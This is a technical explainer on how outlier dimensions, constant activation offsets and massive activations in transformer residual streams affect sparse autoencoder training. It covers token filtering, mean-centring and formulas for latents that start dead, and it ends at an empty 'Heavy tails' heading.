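# Outlier dimensions, activation offsets and massive activations in sparse autoencoder training

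## Sparse autoencoders and the uneven shape of activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs a larger network's internal activations from a few active hidden units. Interpretability researchers train SAEs because neural networks appear to represent many more concepts than they have coordinates by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. An SAE has one hidden layer, which is wider than the activation vector, and a rule that keeps nearly all the hidden units at zero on any given input. A hidden unit and the direction it adds to the output together form a latent, and the directions of all the latents form the dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature, meaning something that the studied model itself represents.

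An SAE's input usually comes from the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every transformer layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, this vector has 768 coordinates. SAEs train best when these vectors are scattered evenly around zero, but in most trained transformers they aren't. Some coordinates hold nearly the same large value on every token. The first token of a text may have a norm fifty times that of its neighbours. Often a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance. These irregularities affect which latents an SAE learns and the scores researchers use to judge it.

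### Encoder, decoder and scores

Write x for an activation vector with d coordinates and n for the number of latents, with n larger than d. In the form that Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) give in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, up to notation, an SAE computes

z = φ( W_enc (x − b) + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder first subtracts the shared bias b from the input. It then computes each latent's pre-activation by taking the dot product of the result with that latent's row of W_enc and adding the latent's own bias from b_enc. The function φ sets most pre-activations to zero, which gives the sparse code z. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of W_dec, by the latent's value in z, sums the results and adds b back. If b equals the mean activation, the encoder works on centred data, but b typically starts at zero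 and the mean has to be learned by gradient descent.

Training minimises the average squared error ‖x − x̂‖², in some designs with an extra penalty. The designs differ mostly in φ:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative pre-activations to zero and adds λ Σ zᵢ to the loss, so that large latent activations cost more than small ones.
- TopK applies ReLU and then keeps only the k largest latent activations for each token.
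- BatchTopK keeps the k × B largest activations across a batch of B tokens, which lets some tokens have more latents than others; after training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and passes a pre-activation through unchanged only if it exceeds that threshold.

Of these, only the L1 penalty grows with the size of a latent's activation. TopK limits how many latents fire, but not how strongly.

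In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models. The GPT-2 SAE had 3,072 latents, four per coordinate, and a k of 64. It trained for 20,000 steps on five million token activations from Wikipedia text, in batches of 4,096. After each step, the code rescaled every decoder direction to unit length.

Three numbers describe how such an SAE performs. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, which for TopK is at most k. The fraction of variance unexplained is

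FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

where μ is the mean activation and E an average over tokens. An SAE that outputs μ for every token scores 1, and a perfect one scores 0. Because the denominator sums squares, a token fifty times as far from the mean as its neighbours counts 2,500 times as much. The remaining measure comes from splicing: the researcher runs the studied model, replaces the activation at the chosen layer with x̂, and lets the later layers compute as usual. The resulting rise in the model's cross-entropy loss is the splice cost.

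On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan report an FVU of 0.0044 and a splice cost of 0.081 nats per predicted token, on top of a loss of 3.96. On Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the FVU is twelve times lower, at 0.00037, but the splice cost is higher, at 0.115 nats. Although losses in different models are only loosely comparable, a larger splice cost alongside a near-perfect FVU is a reason to ask what the FVU is averaging over. Delisle and Tan therefore also compute a content FVU, which is the same ratio with the direction of greatest variance projected out.

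### Three irregularities

A constant offset is a large value that some coordinates hold on every token. Each activation can be written as x = μ + s, where μ is the mean and s varies from token to token. The offset makes μ large compared with a typical s. It raises every token's norm by a similar amount, so no token stands out. The offset does not affect the covariance matrix, which is computed after subtracting μ, but principal component analysis without centring produces a spurious top component along μ. Simon and colleagues measure the offset by the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. They find γ below 1 in GPT-2 and around 15 in AlphaFold3, the protein-structure model. A high γ can leave many SAE latents dead, meaning that they never fire, while others fire on nearly every input.

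In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that one coordinate, number 927, had uniformly large values across all image patches in a vision transformer trained by masked autoencoding. They did not classify it as a massive activation because it was not specific to particular tokens.

Massive activations are extreme values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. That paper loosely defines them as values with a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state. Unlike an offset, they leave most token norms ordinary and make a handful enormous. They shift the mean only a little because they are rare, but they increase the variance a great deal because each value's contribution grows with its square.

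Variance can also be concentrated in a few directions, whatever the cause. The mean may be zero and the norms may show no separate group of very large values, while the covariance spectrum (the list of variances along the principal components) starts with a few large entries and drops steeply. Simon and colleagues found this in a few layers, mostly of protein and genomic models, where latents kept dying after they had removed the mean.

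| | Mean | Token norms | Covariance spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Large | Higher on all tokens alike | No trace |
| Massive activations | Shifted modestly towards the spikes | Mostly ordinary, a few enormous | One entry far above the rest |
| Variance in few directions | Can be zero | No separate group of giants needed | A few large entries, then a steep drop |

The categories overlap because massive activations produce concentrated variance. They fall in the same few coordinates each time, so they stretch the data along one line, which becomes the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan measured, PC1 accounted for 99.9% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, 96.9% in GPT-2, 96.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and 96.2% in Pythia-1.4B. The share was lower in the Gemma-2 models, at 78% for the 2B version and 69% for the 9B. A researcher cannot tell from the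 spectrum alone whether a few tokens or all of them are responsible for such a figure, but can usually tell from the norms.

Terminology adds to the confusion. Dettmers and colleagues had already identified "outlier features" in 2022, in work on compressing language models. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe these as a property of a coordinate across all tokens and contrast them with massive activations. Simon and colleagues class them as token-level outliers and contrast them with offsets. The criterion, as Sun, Chen and colleagues applied it, requires a magnitude above 6.0 on at least 6% of tokens and in at least a quarter of layers. A coordinate could meet it while staying below 6.0 on nine tokens out of ten, so neither description is exactly wrong. Outlier features and massive activations clearly occur in different coordinates, since the criterion picks out 10 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B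 and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them has a massive activation.

### Where massive activations come from

The 2024 paper gave the phenomenon its name and its first systematic measurements. These are the values that Sun, Chen and colleagues recorded in three models:

| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Median magnitude | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or newline |
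| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" |

In LLaMA2-70B, massive activations reach magnitudes above 15,000. They are also very rare. A short input to LLaMA2-7B produces about 40,000 activations at a given layer, and at most four of them are massive.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how models in the Llama and Qwen families produce these values. The process begins with the first token, which can attend only to itself because tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear function of its own vector, the same in every text, and in the early layers this function turns the vector towards one particular direction, s. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary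 item in first position, between 98.4% and 99.9% of them developed massive activations, depending on the model. The same items rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and newlines also develop massive activations, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves whatever came before, so they are processed almost like a first token.

Next comes an early feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. In LLaMA2-7B its output in a spike coordinate j is approximately

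output_j ≈ λ_j (s · h)²

where h is the token's normalised vector. The gain λ_j is very large in the spike coordinates, and ordinary coordinates have nothing like it. The square does the rest: tokens with a negligible projection on s get almost nothing, and tokens well aligned with s get values in the thousands. All the spike coordinates share nearly the same s, which explains why they rise together and keep almost fixed ratios to one another.

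Once the spike appears, it persists through the middle layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and the middle layers' additions in those coordinates are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the spike. In LLaMA2-7B, it appears at the feed-forward block of layer 2 and remains until the feed-forward block of layer 31, out of 32, adds values of similar size and opposite sign. The variance shows the same rise, plateau and fall. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance through Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model. It was 5% at the embedding, 21% after layer 1 (counting from 0), 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. It stayed above 87% through layer 8 and was down to 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, the share was around 4 to 5% at every depth, so the dominant direction is a result of training. The choice of layer therefore determines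 how strong these effects are in the activations an SAE is trained on.

Before each attention block, the model normalises every token's vector. Llama models use RMSNorm, which rescales a vector h to √d · h/‖h‖, so that all tokens enter attention with the same norm. For LLaMA2-7B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, Sun, Chen and colleagues give average spike values of about 2,557 and −1,507. A vector with these spikes has a norm of about 2,968, so normalisation multiplies every coordinate by 64/2,968, or 0.0216. The spikes become 55 and −33, and a coordinate at the median magnitude of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. Almost nothing the token's vector held about the text remains in the attention block's input. Since the ratio between the spikes is nearly fixed, normalisation turns every spike token into nearly the same vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that spike tokens' vectors varied before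 the amplifying block but had cosine similarities close to 1 just after it.

Attention heads can then use that vector as a fixed reference point. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it may attend to, and the keys of spike tokens, built from about two coordinates, hardly change from text to text. In many heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this nearly constant key than to the other keys. The spike token therefore receives most of the attention in those heads, regardless of its meaning, and becomes an attention sink. According to Sun, Chen and colleagues, the sink tokens' contribution to the attention output is almost identical at every position, so it acts as an implicit bias term. The 2026 paper adds that sinks make some heads favour nearby context.

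"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" (2024) provides the best evidence that these activations act as biases. Setting the four massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear raised perplexity on WikiText from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. Neither did setting the massive ones to their averages over 100 texts, which left perplexity at 5.47. The model therefore depends on these values, even though they carry almost no information about the particular text.

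Delisle and Tan ran a related test on PC1 as a whole, and the results were less uniform. Fixing every token's PC1 coefficient at the overall mean raised the loss from 3.93 to 4.73 nats in GPT-2, from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Giving each token the average coefficient for its position instead brought the loss back to 3.93 in GPT-2 and 2.60 in Llama, as one would expect if PC1 mostly marks the first token. In Qwen, the loss was still 4.44. Qwen's dominant direction remains strong without the first token, so averages by position would blur a signal that falls on different tokens in different texts.

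Massive activations are one way of producing attention sinks, but sinks can also form when the largest activations are much smaller. The 2024 paper had suggested a closer tie, because GPT-2 models trained with explicit, learnable key and value biases in each head performed as well as ordinary ones and developed no massive activations. In later experiments, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, varying one design choice at a time. The baseline had a largest activation of 3,818 and a sink ratio, a measure of how prevalent sinks are, of 46%. Adding a normalisation at the output of each block cut the largest activation to 520 and left the sink ratio at 45%, with slightly better perplexity. Replacing normalisation with a bounded function that acts on each coordinate separately cut the largest activation to 153, and the sink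 ratio rose to 61%. The now standard practice of normalising only the input to each block thus favours the formation of sinks through massive activations.

The size of these spikes is also rather arbitrary. The largest activation reached 12,275 without weight decay and 1,848 with twice the training data, but sinks and perplexity did not change correspondingly in either case. Anyone training an SAE has to measure the spikes in their own model, because they can't be inferred from the name of its architecture or from its quality.

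### A running example

A made-up dataset shows how much a few tokens can distort the statistics. Suppose 1% of tokens have the activation 3,000v, where v is a fixed unit vector, as the first token in each 100-token context might. The other 99% have mean zero, no component along v, and a mean squared norm of 3,600, so their typical norm is about 60.

Only the spike tokens contribute to the mean:

μ = 0.01 × 3000v + 0.99 × 0 = 30v

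The mean squared norm is

E‖x‖² = 0.01 × 3000² + 0.99 × 3600 = 90,000 + 3,564 = 93,564

and its square root, the root-mean-square norm, is about 306. No token has a norm anywhere near that. It is five times the norm of an ordinary token and a tenth of the norm of a spike.

For the variance, subtract the squared mean. Along v this leaves 90,000 − 30² = 89,100, and in all directions together 93,564 − 900 = 92,664. No token has a component along v and another component at the same time, so v does not covary with any other direction and is itself a principal component. It must be the first, since all the other directions share only 3,564 between them. Its share of the variance is

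w1 = 89,100 / 92,664 ≈ 0.96

More generally, if a fraction p of tokens has norm N along v and the rest have mean squared norm r², then v's share of the variance is w1 = pN² / (pN² + r²). Because N is squared, this share can stay large even when spikes are rare. With one spike token in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, v would still account for 71% of the variance.

The offset ratio γ, by contrast, is 30 divided by √92,664, or about 0.1, so by this measure the raw activations look almost perfectly centred. The example therefore has massive activations and concentrated variance but hardly any constant offset, roughly like GPT-2.

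The example's norms also resemble GPT-2's. In Delisle and Tan's data, 1.4% of GPT-2's tokens have very large norms. Their error figures imply a variance of about 4,060 per token outside PC1, so an ordinary token typically has a norm near 64. For PC1 to hold 96.9% of the total variance, the large tokens must have norms of around 3,000. Real activations are less regular than the example. Spikes vary by a few percent from text to text, and ordinary tokens have some component along PC1. The mean also need not point exactly along PC1, as it does in the example. In Pythia-1.4B, the absolute cosine between the mean and PC1 is 0.949.

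## Choosing which tokens to train on

The simplest way to protect an SAE from massive activations is to train it without the tokens that carry them. These tokens are rare and hold almost no information about the text, but they have a huge influence on training because the loss squares each error.

Suppose an untrained SAE outputs roughly zero for every input. In the running example, a spike token then has a squared error of 9,000,000, compared with about 3,600 for an ordinary token. A batch of 4,096 activations contains about 41 spike tokens. Their errors add up to 369 million, while those of the other 4,055 tokens add up to 14.6 million, so 1% of the tokens produce 96% of the loss.

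The gradients are equally skewed towards spikes. Each token contributes the gradient −2(x − x̂)zᵢ to the decoder direction of latent i. Early in training, both the error and the latent's activation grow in proportion to the token's norm, so a spike with fifty times the norm of an ordinary token contributes a gradient 2,500 times as large. The optimiser can't correct this, because it rescales the gradient only after the tokens' contributions have been summed over the batch.

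Spikes are easy to learn because they are all nearly alike, but the SAE has to reconstruct them very precisely before ordinary tokens contribute much to the loss. If it gets a spike's length wrong by 2%, the error is 60 and the squared error is 3,600, the same as if it failed to reconstruct an ordinary token at all. According to figures from Delisle and Tan for trained SAEs, large-norm tokens produced less than 1% of the squared error outside PC1 in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they made up 1.9% of the tokens but produced about a quarter of that error.

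### Filters by position and by norm

Researchers can drop tokens by identity or position, usually the BOS token, the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, padding (filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long) and whatever token comes first. They can instead drop every activation whose norm exceeds some multiple of the median norm. The median is a better reference than an average because spikes barely change it. In the running example, the median is about 60, so a cutoff of ten times the median is about 600 and removes every spike. A cutoff of ten times the root-mean-square norm would be 3,060 and remove none.

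Most released suites filter tokens by identity. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, excluding activations from BOS, EOS and padding tokens. According to Delisle and Tan, Gemma Scope 2, its successor for the Gemma 3 models, excludes the same tokens. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. It cut each document to 1,024 tokens, added a BOS token at the start and ran the model, then discarded the BOS and EOS activations before training the SAEs.

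For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, Alibaba's Qwen Team instead dropped activations with extremely large norms to stabilise training. These were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token. The team did not publish its cutoff, but users of these SAEs need one to recognise the tokens left out of training.

Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs removed the same 0.8% of tokens, or about one per 128-token context, and PC1's share of the variance fell from over 99% to under 3%. At layer 30, the two lower cutoffs still removed 0.8% of tokens and cut PC1's share from 75% to 8%, but the cutoff of 20 removed nothing. Spikes stand out less from ordinary tokens near the end of this model, so a cutoff that works in the middle layers can fail in later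 ones.

### Where the remaining spikes sit

Dropping the first position works only if the spikes are all there. Delisle and Tan tested this by excluding tokens and then recomputing PC1 on the rest. These are PC1's shares of the variance, in texts of up to 128 tokens:

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Without special tokens as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
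| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2, and in Llama with its BOS token, the first position accounts for the whole problem. In Pythia and Qwen, many spikes must come later in the text, and counts of large-norm tokens confirm this. In Delisle and Tan's data for Pythia-1.4B, about 1.3% of tokens come first in their text but 2.9% have large norms, so more than half of the large-norm tokens come later. The large-norm share is 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 1.4% in GPT-2, where hardly any fall outside the first position.

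Delisle and Tan do not identify these later tokens. Delimiters are likely candidates, since Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations on the first full stop or newline in LLaMA2-7B. A filter that misses even a tenth of the spikes can leave PC1 dominant, because one spike per thousand tokens was enough to make it dominant in the running example.

Running Llama-3.1-8B without BOS defeats the position filter. The formula for w1 in the running example gives a rough idea of how many spikes move. Rearranged, it becomes

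w1 / (1 − w1) = pN² / r²

so this ratio is proportional to the total squared norm of the spikes. Without BOS, dropping the first position cut the ratio from about 56 to about 10. Roughly a fifth of the spikes' total squared norm was therefore at later positions. With BOS, there was almost nothing left to find there. This is a good reason to follow He and colleagues in giving the model its BOS token and discarding the activation afterwards. A missing BOS does not always scatter the spikes, however, since GPT-2 also ran without one and kept them in the first position.

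Gemma-2-2B probably has spikes only on BOS, although it first appears to have them on several special tokens. Delisle and Tan define the first position as position zero of the batch array. If padding comes before the text, position zero holds padding in all but the longest texts, and BOS comes later.

The token counts fit this explanation. Adding BOS to 128 texts added only 78 tokens, so the other 50 texts must already have filled the 128-token window and lost a token at the end. BOS would be at position zero only in those 50. Removing 50 of 128 equal spikes should lower PC1's share from 76.5% to about 67%, which is what Delisle and Tan measured. With a 512-token window, which none of the texts filled, dropping position zero changed nothing. A position filter should therefore count from the first real token, or check the token's identity.

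Gemma has no dominant direction to remove when BOS is left out, but leaving it out is not a good remedy because the SAE would then describe the model in a setting where one of its usual components is missing.

Context length matters too, because first tokens make up a smaller share of the tokens in longer contexts. Delisle and Tan found that, on Pythia-160M with full contexts, PC1's share was 88% with 128 tokens per context, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. Two researchers who use the same model, layer and filter can therefore train on quite different distributions if their context lengths differ.

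A norm filter can catch the later spikes that a position filter misses. Alternatively, PC1 bypass keeps every token in training and handles the PC1 component outside the SAE.

### Errors on the excluded tokens

To measure what filtering costs, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on four models after removing activations with more than ten times the median norm, measured from the mean. They compared these with standard SAEs trained on all tokens. In each cell below, the standard SAE comes first and the filtered one second:

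| Model | FVU, all tokens | Loss with SAE spliced in, nats | FVU, tokens below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0043 / 3.53 | 4.11 / 5.32 | 0.0944 / 0.0930 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0091 / 0.0795 | 3.20 / 3.50 | 0.1287 / 0.1282 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 / 0.315 | 2.50 / 2.87 | 0.0135 / 0.0167 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0440 / 6.44 | 3.04 / 3.77 | 0.1739 / 0.1716 |

The filtered SAEs do very poorly at reconstructing tokens they never trained on. The GPT-2 SAE had an FVU of 3.53 on these tokens, so its squared error was about three and a half times what it would have been if the SAE had always output the mean.

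The running example shows how an SAE can do so much worse than nothing. After filtering, no training token has a component along v, so training never adjusts the encoder weights in that direction and they keep their random starting values. In 768 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 0.036 along any given direction. A spike with a norm of 3,000 therefore produces pre-activations of around 108 in magnitude, positive or negative, which is larger than the norm of an ordinary token. TopK keeps the 64 largest, and the decoder adds up 64 long vectors whose directions it learned for other purposes.

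On tokens below the cutoff, removing the spikes lowered FVU by only 1.5% in GPT-2, 1.4% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.4% in Pythia-1.4B, and raised it by 23% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In most of these models, removing them evidently frees little capacity for ordinary tokens.

Delisle and Tan do not explain the result for Qwen, but one possible cause is the mean. In the running example, the spikes pull the mean to 30v, so after centring, every ordinary token sits at −30 along v. Dropping the spikes later does not remove this displacement, which contributes 900 of the ordinary tokens' mean squared norm of 4,500. The displacement seems to be much larger in Qwen, where about 95% of the ordinary tokens' squared distance from the mean lies along PC1, judging by the ratio of total to content FVU below the cutoff. If Delisle and Tan kept the original mean after filtering, the SAE had to reconstruct a large constant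 on every token. The standard SAE had the same displacement in its inputs, so this can't be the full explanation, but it is a reason to compute the mean after filtering.

Only about 1.4% of GPT-2's tokens have large norms, yet the SAE trained without them raised the spliced loss by 1.2 nats more than the standard SAE did. The excluded tokens include attention sinks, so if the SAE replaces a sink's activation with a wrong vector, predictions get worse throughout the text.

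Anyone who splices a filtered SAE into a model must pass the excluded tokens' activations through unchanged. Leaving those tokens out of the average loss is not enough, because replacing their activations does harm at the remaining tokens. The same rule applies when researchers use the SAE to change the model's behaviour. The rule is easy to follow with an identity filter, which requires only the token list, but a norm filter requires the original cutoff.

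Lieberum and colleagues also masked special tokens when they averaged their evaluation results, which is consistent with their training data. Their scores therefore measure only how well the SAEs reconstruct activations on other tokens.

### Special tokens in chat models

Dropping all special tokens is harder to justify in chat models, where these tokens also mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. A marker late in a conversation can attend to everything before it. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye et al., 2025) argues that SAEs for chat models should train on whole conversations with the markers in place.

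Sparse autoencoder training commonly joins documents together and cuts the result into blocks of equal length. Tokens can attend to anything earlier in their block, so the activations in one conversation partly reflect unrelated text. Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST) is designed mainly to avoid this. It runs the model on one conversation at a time, formatted with the model's own chat template, and only then puts the activations into a shared buffer for shuffling.

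Li and colleagues compared FAST with two baselines that used blocks of 2,048 tokens. One baseline used text from a public pretraining collection, and the other used the same conversations as FAST, joined together and then cut into blocks. Each method used 40.96 million training tokens, and the experiments covered seven Llama and Qwen models.

The abstract reports an error of 0.6468 for FAST and 5.1985 for the baseline. Both numbers are base-2 logarithms of the mean squared error, and they cover only the special tokens in one SAE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The mean squared errors themselves are about 1.6 and 37. That baseline was trained on pretraining text, where chat markers would be rare or absent. Another baseline, trained on conversations, had an error of about 2.8, which is 1.8 times FAST's error rather than 23 times.

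The gap can be much smaller when error is measured over all tokens. In one SAE on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, FAST's error was 16.5% lower than the pretraining baseline's but only 2.3% lower than the conversation baseline's.

A further comparison, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gives a rough estimate of how much the special tokens contribute to the improvement. Li and colleagues limited FAST to 2,048 tokens as well, to rule out an effect of context length. In units of 10⁻⁵, the error over all tokens was 3.5 for the conversation baseline and 2.3 for FAST. On special tokens, it was 71 for the baseline and 12 for FAST. The error fell nearly fifty times as much on special tokens as it did overall, so special tokens could account for all of the improvement if they made up about 2% of the tokens. They would in a conversation with three markers in each 150-token turn, so the error on ordinary text may have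 barely changed.

Even the improvement on special tokens could come from better reconstruction of either massive activations or turn markers, and an average over all special tokens can't separate the two. A chat template usually opens with a special token, which occupies the first position and is likely to have a massive activation. Training in blocks includes one first position per 2,048 tokens, whereas FAST includes one per conversation, and 96.6% of the conversations were no longer than 2,048 tokens. FAST's SAEs were therefore trained on more massive activations.

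Two other results support FAST without relying on reconstruction errors. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge interpretability, and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it gave high scores to 21.1% of FAST's latents, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for the baselines. They also placed 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation and found that the gradients became noisier during the first 100 training steps. This fits their account of unrelated context, but the added text also moves the conversation's opening token out of the first position, which may change where the spike falls.

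Li and colleagues steered a model with latents that respond to special tokens, adding their decoder directions to the residual stream while the model answered 1,010 instructions. At strengths between 15 and 50 the answers became more relevant and engaging, and above 100 they became repetitive. This result is too weak to support Li and colleagues' suggestion that these latents encode essential reasoning capabilities, since massive activations also have a large effect on a model's output while carrying almost no information about the text. To show that these latents differ from others, one would have to compare their effects with those of unrelated latents at the same strengths.

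Keeping turn markers is still reasonable because, unlike the opening token, they can hold information about the conversation so far. For a chat model, a sensible filter would drop the opening token and any other token with an extreme norm, and keep the remaining turn markers.

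## Subtracting the mean activation

A constant offset is present on every token, so dropping tokens can't remove it, unlike massive activations, which occur on only a few tokens. Researchers instead centre the activations by subtracting the mean μ, or another estimate of the centre, before the encoder multiplies them by its weights.

Simon and colleagues found that in the worst models most latents were already dead at initialisation. They had expected a large offset to kill latents slowly, by distorting the gradients until training broke down.

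### Shift and signal

The explanation starts with the pre-activation of a single latent. Both biases typically start at zero, so the pre-activation of latent i is the dot product of its encoder row wᵢ with the activation x. Writing x as μ + (x − μ) splits this into two terms:

wᵢ · x = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

The first term is the shift, which is the same for every token. The second is the signal, which depends on the token.

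Suppose one coordinate is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on the large coordinate has a shift of +10, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 has a shift of −10. If the encoder rows have unit length, the signal has a standard deviation of about 1, so it almost never outweighs either shift. The first latent therefore fires on almost every token and the second on almost none. Most latents would have even larger shifts, because the typical weight in 768 dimensions is 0.036, which gives a shift of 36.

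With ReLU, a large negative shift therefore makes a latent dead, and a large positive shift makes it always on. TopK keeps only the k largest activations, so a latent with a moderate positive shift may pass the ReLU but never be selected, because the few latents with the largest shifts outrank it on every token. Simon and colleagues call latents with a large negative shift "dead by ReLU" and those that are always outranked "dead by TopK".

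### How many latents start dead

Simon and colleagues derive a death rate for each case. The rate depends on the activations only through the offset ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖. They assume that encoder rows start as random unit vectors, each latent's signal is normally distributed over tokens, tokens are independent, and coordinates aren't strongly correlated.

The dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector is close to normal, with a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by √d. Across latents, the shift therefore has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. A token's mean squared distance from μ is the sum of the coordinates' variances, ‖σ‖², so the signal has a typical standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d.

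A latent with a shift of −t fires only on tokens where its signal exceeds t. Among N tokens, the expected number of these is N × [1 − Φ(t√d/‖σ‖)], where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Simon and colleagues count the latent as dead if this number is below one. That happens when t is greater than C‖σ‖/√d, with

C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

For 100,000 tokens, C is 4.26. The number of tokens matters little, since ten times as many would raise C only to 4.75. The share of latents whose shift falls below −C‖σ‖/√d is then

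P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C‖σ‖/‖μ‖) = Φ(−C/γ)

The factor √d has cancelled, so the same formula applies to AlphaFold3 with 384 coordinates and to a model with 4,096.

Under TopK, a latent has to beat the other latents' pre-activations, not just zero. When γ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that the signal hardly changes their order. The bar for entering the top k therefore stays close to the same value on every token, t_k‖μ‖/√d, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). Replacing zero with this bar gives

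P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

This rate covers every latent that never enters the top k, including those that are also dead by ReLU. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42, and the formulas give:

| γ | Dead by ReLU | Never in the top 64 | Latents still alive under TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% | About 7,900 |
| 8 | 30% | 97% | About 240 |
| 15 | 39% | 98.4% | About 130 |

The TopK figure for γ = 1 is approximate, because the threshold for entering the top k varies from token to token when the shifts are small. As γ grows, the ReLU rate approaches 50%, since half of the shifts are negative. The TopK rate approaches 1 − k/n, or 99.2%, as the same 64 latents come to fire on every token.

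In a ReLU SAE, as many latents start always on as start dead, because the normal distribution is symmetric. At γ = 15, 39% never fire, 39% fire on every input, and only 22% fire on some inputs but not others.

For AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15, Simon and colleagues measured an initial death rate of 98%, almost exactly as predicted. For ESM3, a protein language model, they report 83%. They don't name the layer, but if it is layer 24, which they used for most of their ESM3 experiments, γ is about 8 and the formula predicts 97%. That is too high, partly because of the shape of the signal's distribution.

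### Testing the formula

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic vectors with 50 coordinates. Each vector was the sum of five directions drawn from a known set of 100, each with a random positive strength, plus a constant offset in one coordinate. As they increased the offset, γ rose from about 1 to 50, and the share of dead latents rose with each increase. The ReLU death rates followed the formula closely, and the TopK death rates did so once γ exceeded 3. When they held the offset fixed and varied the spread of the data, the death rates followed the same curves, which shows that the ratio of offset to spread matters, not just the size of the offset.

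They then measured γ and initial death rates in 454 layers from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between γ and the death rate was 0.82 for latents dead by ReLU and 0.89 for latents dead by TopK, without any fitting.

The rank correlation is strong evidence that γ puts layers in roughly the right order, but it doesn't measure how accurate the predicted rates are. The 454 layers are also not fully independent, because neighbouring layers of a model read from the same residual stream. Only 87 of the layers came from language models (GPT-2, Pythia and ModernBERT). The test included no Llama, Qwen or Gemma models, for which the largest SAE suites exist.

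Simon and colleagues trained the SAEs on the original activations, but normalised each token's activation to the same length before computing γ. They normalised the activations because a token's norm doesn't affect which latents have the largest pre-activations. With zero biases, doubling an activation doubles every pre-activation and leaves their order unchanged. But a few tokens with enormous norms do affect raw γ, because they increase the standard deviations much more than the mean.

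Raw γ can be very misleading, as a variation on the running example shows. Suppose the ordinary tokens, whose norm is about 60, also share an offset of 300 in a direction perpendicular to the spikes. The mean then has a norm of about 299, but the spikes raise ‖σ‖ to about 306, so raw γ is roughly 1 and the TopK formula predicts 3% dead. If every token is scaled to the same norm, the spikes count as only 1% of the data, γ is about 4, and the formula predicts 91% dead. The second prediction is the relevant one because nearly all of the tokens have the strong offset.

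This happens in real models too. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, normalising raised γ by a median factor of 5.3, and by a factor of 16.9 in the most affected layer. Without normalisation, the correlation between γ and death across the model's layers was −0.61, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The median factor was 2.5 in GPT-2 but only 1.1 in ESM3, whose tokens already have similar norms.

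### Heavy tails

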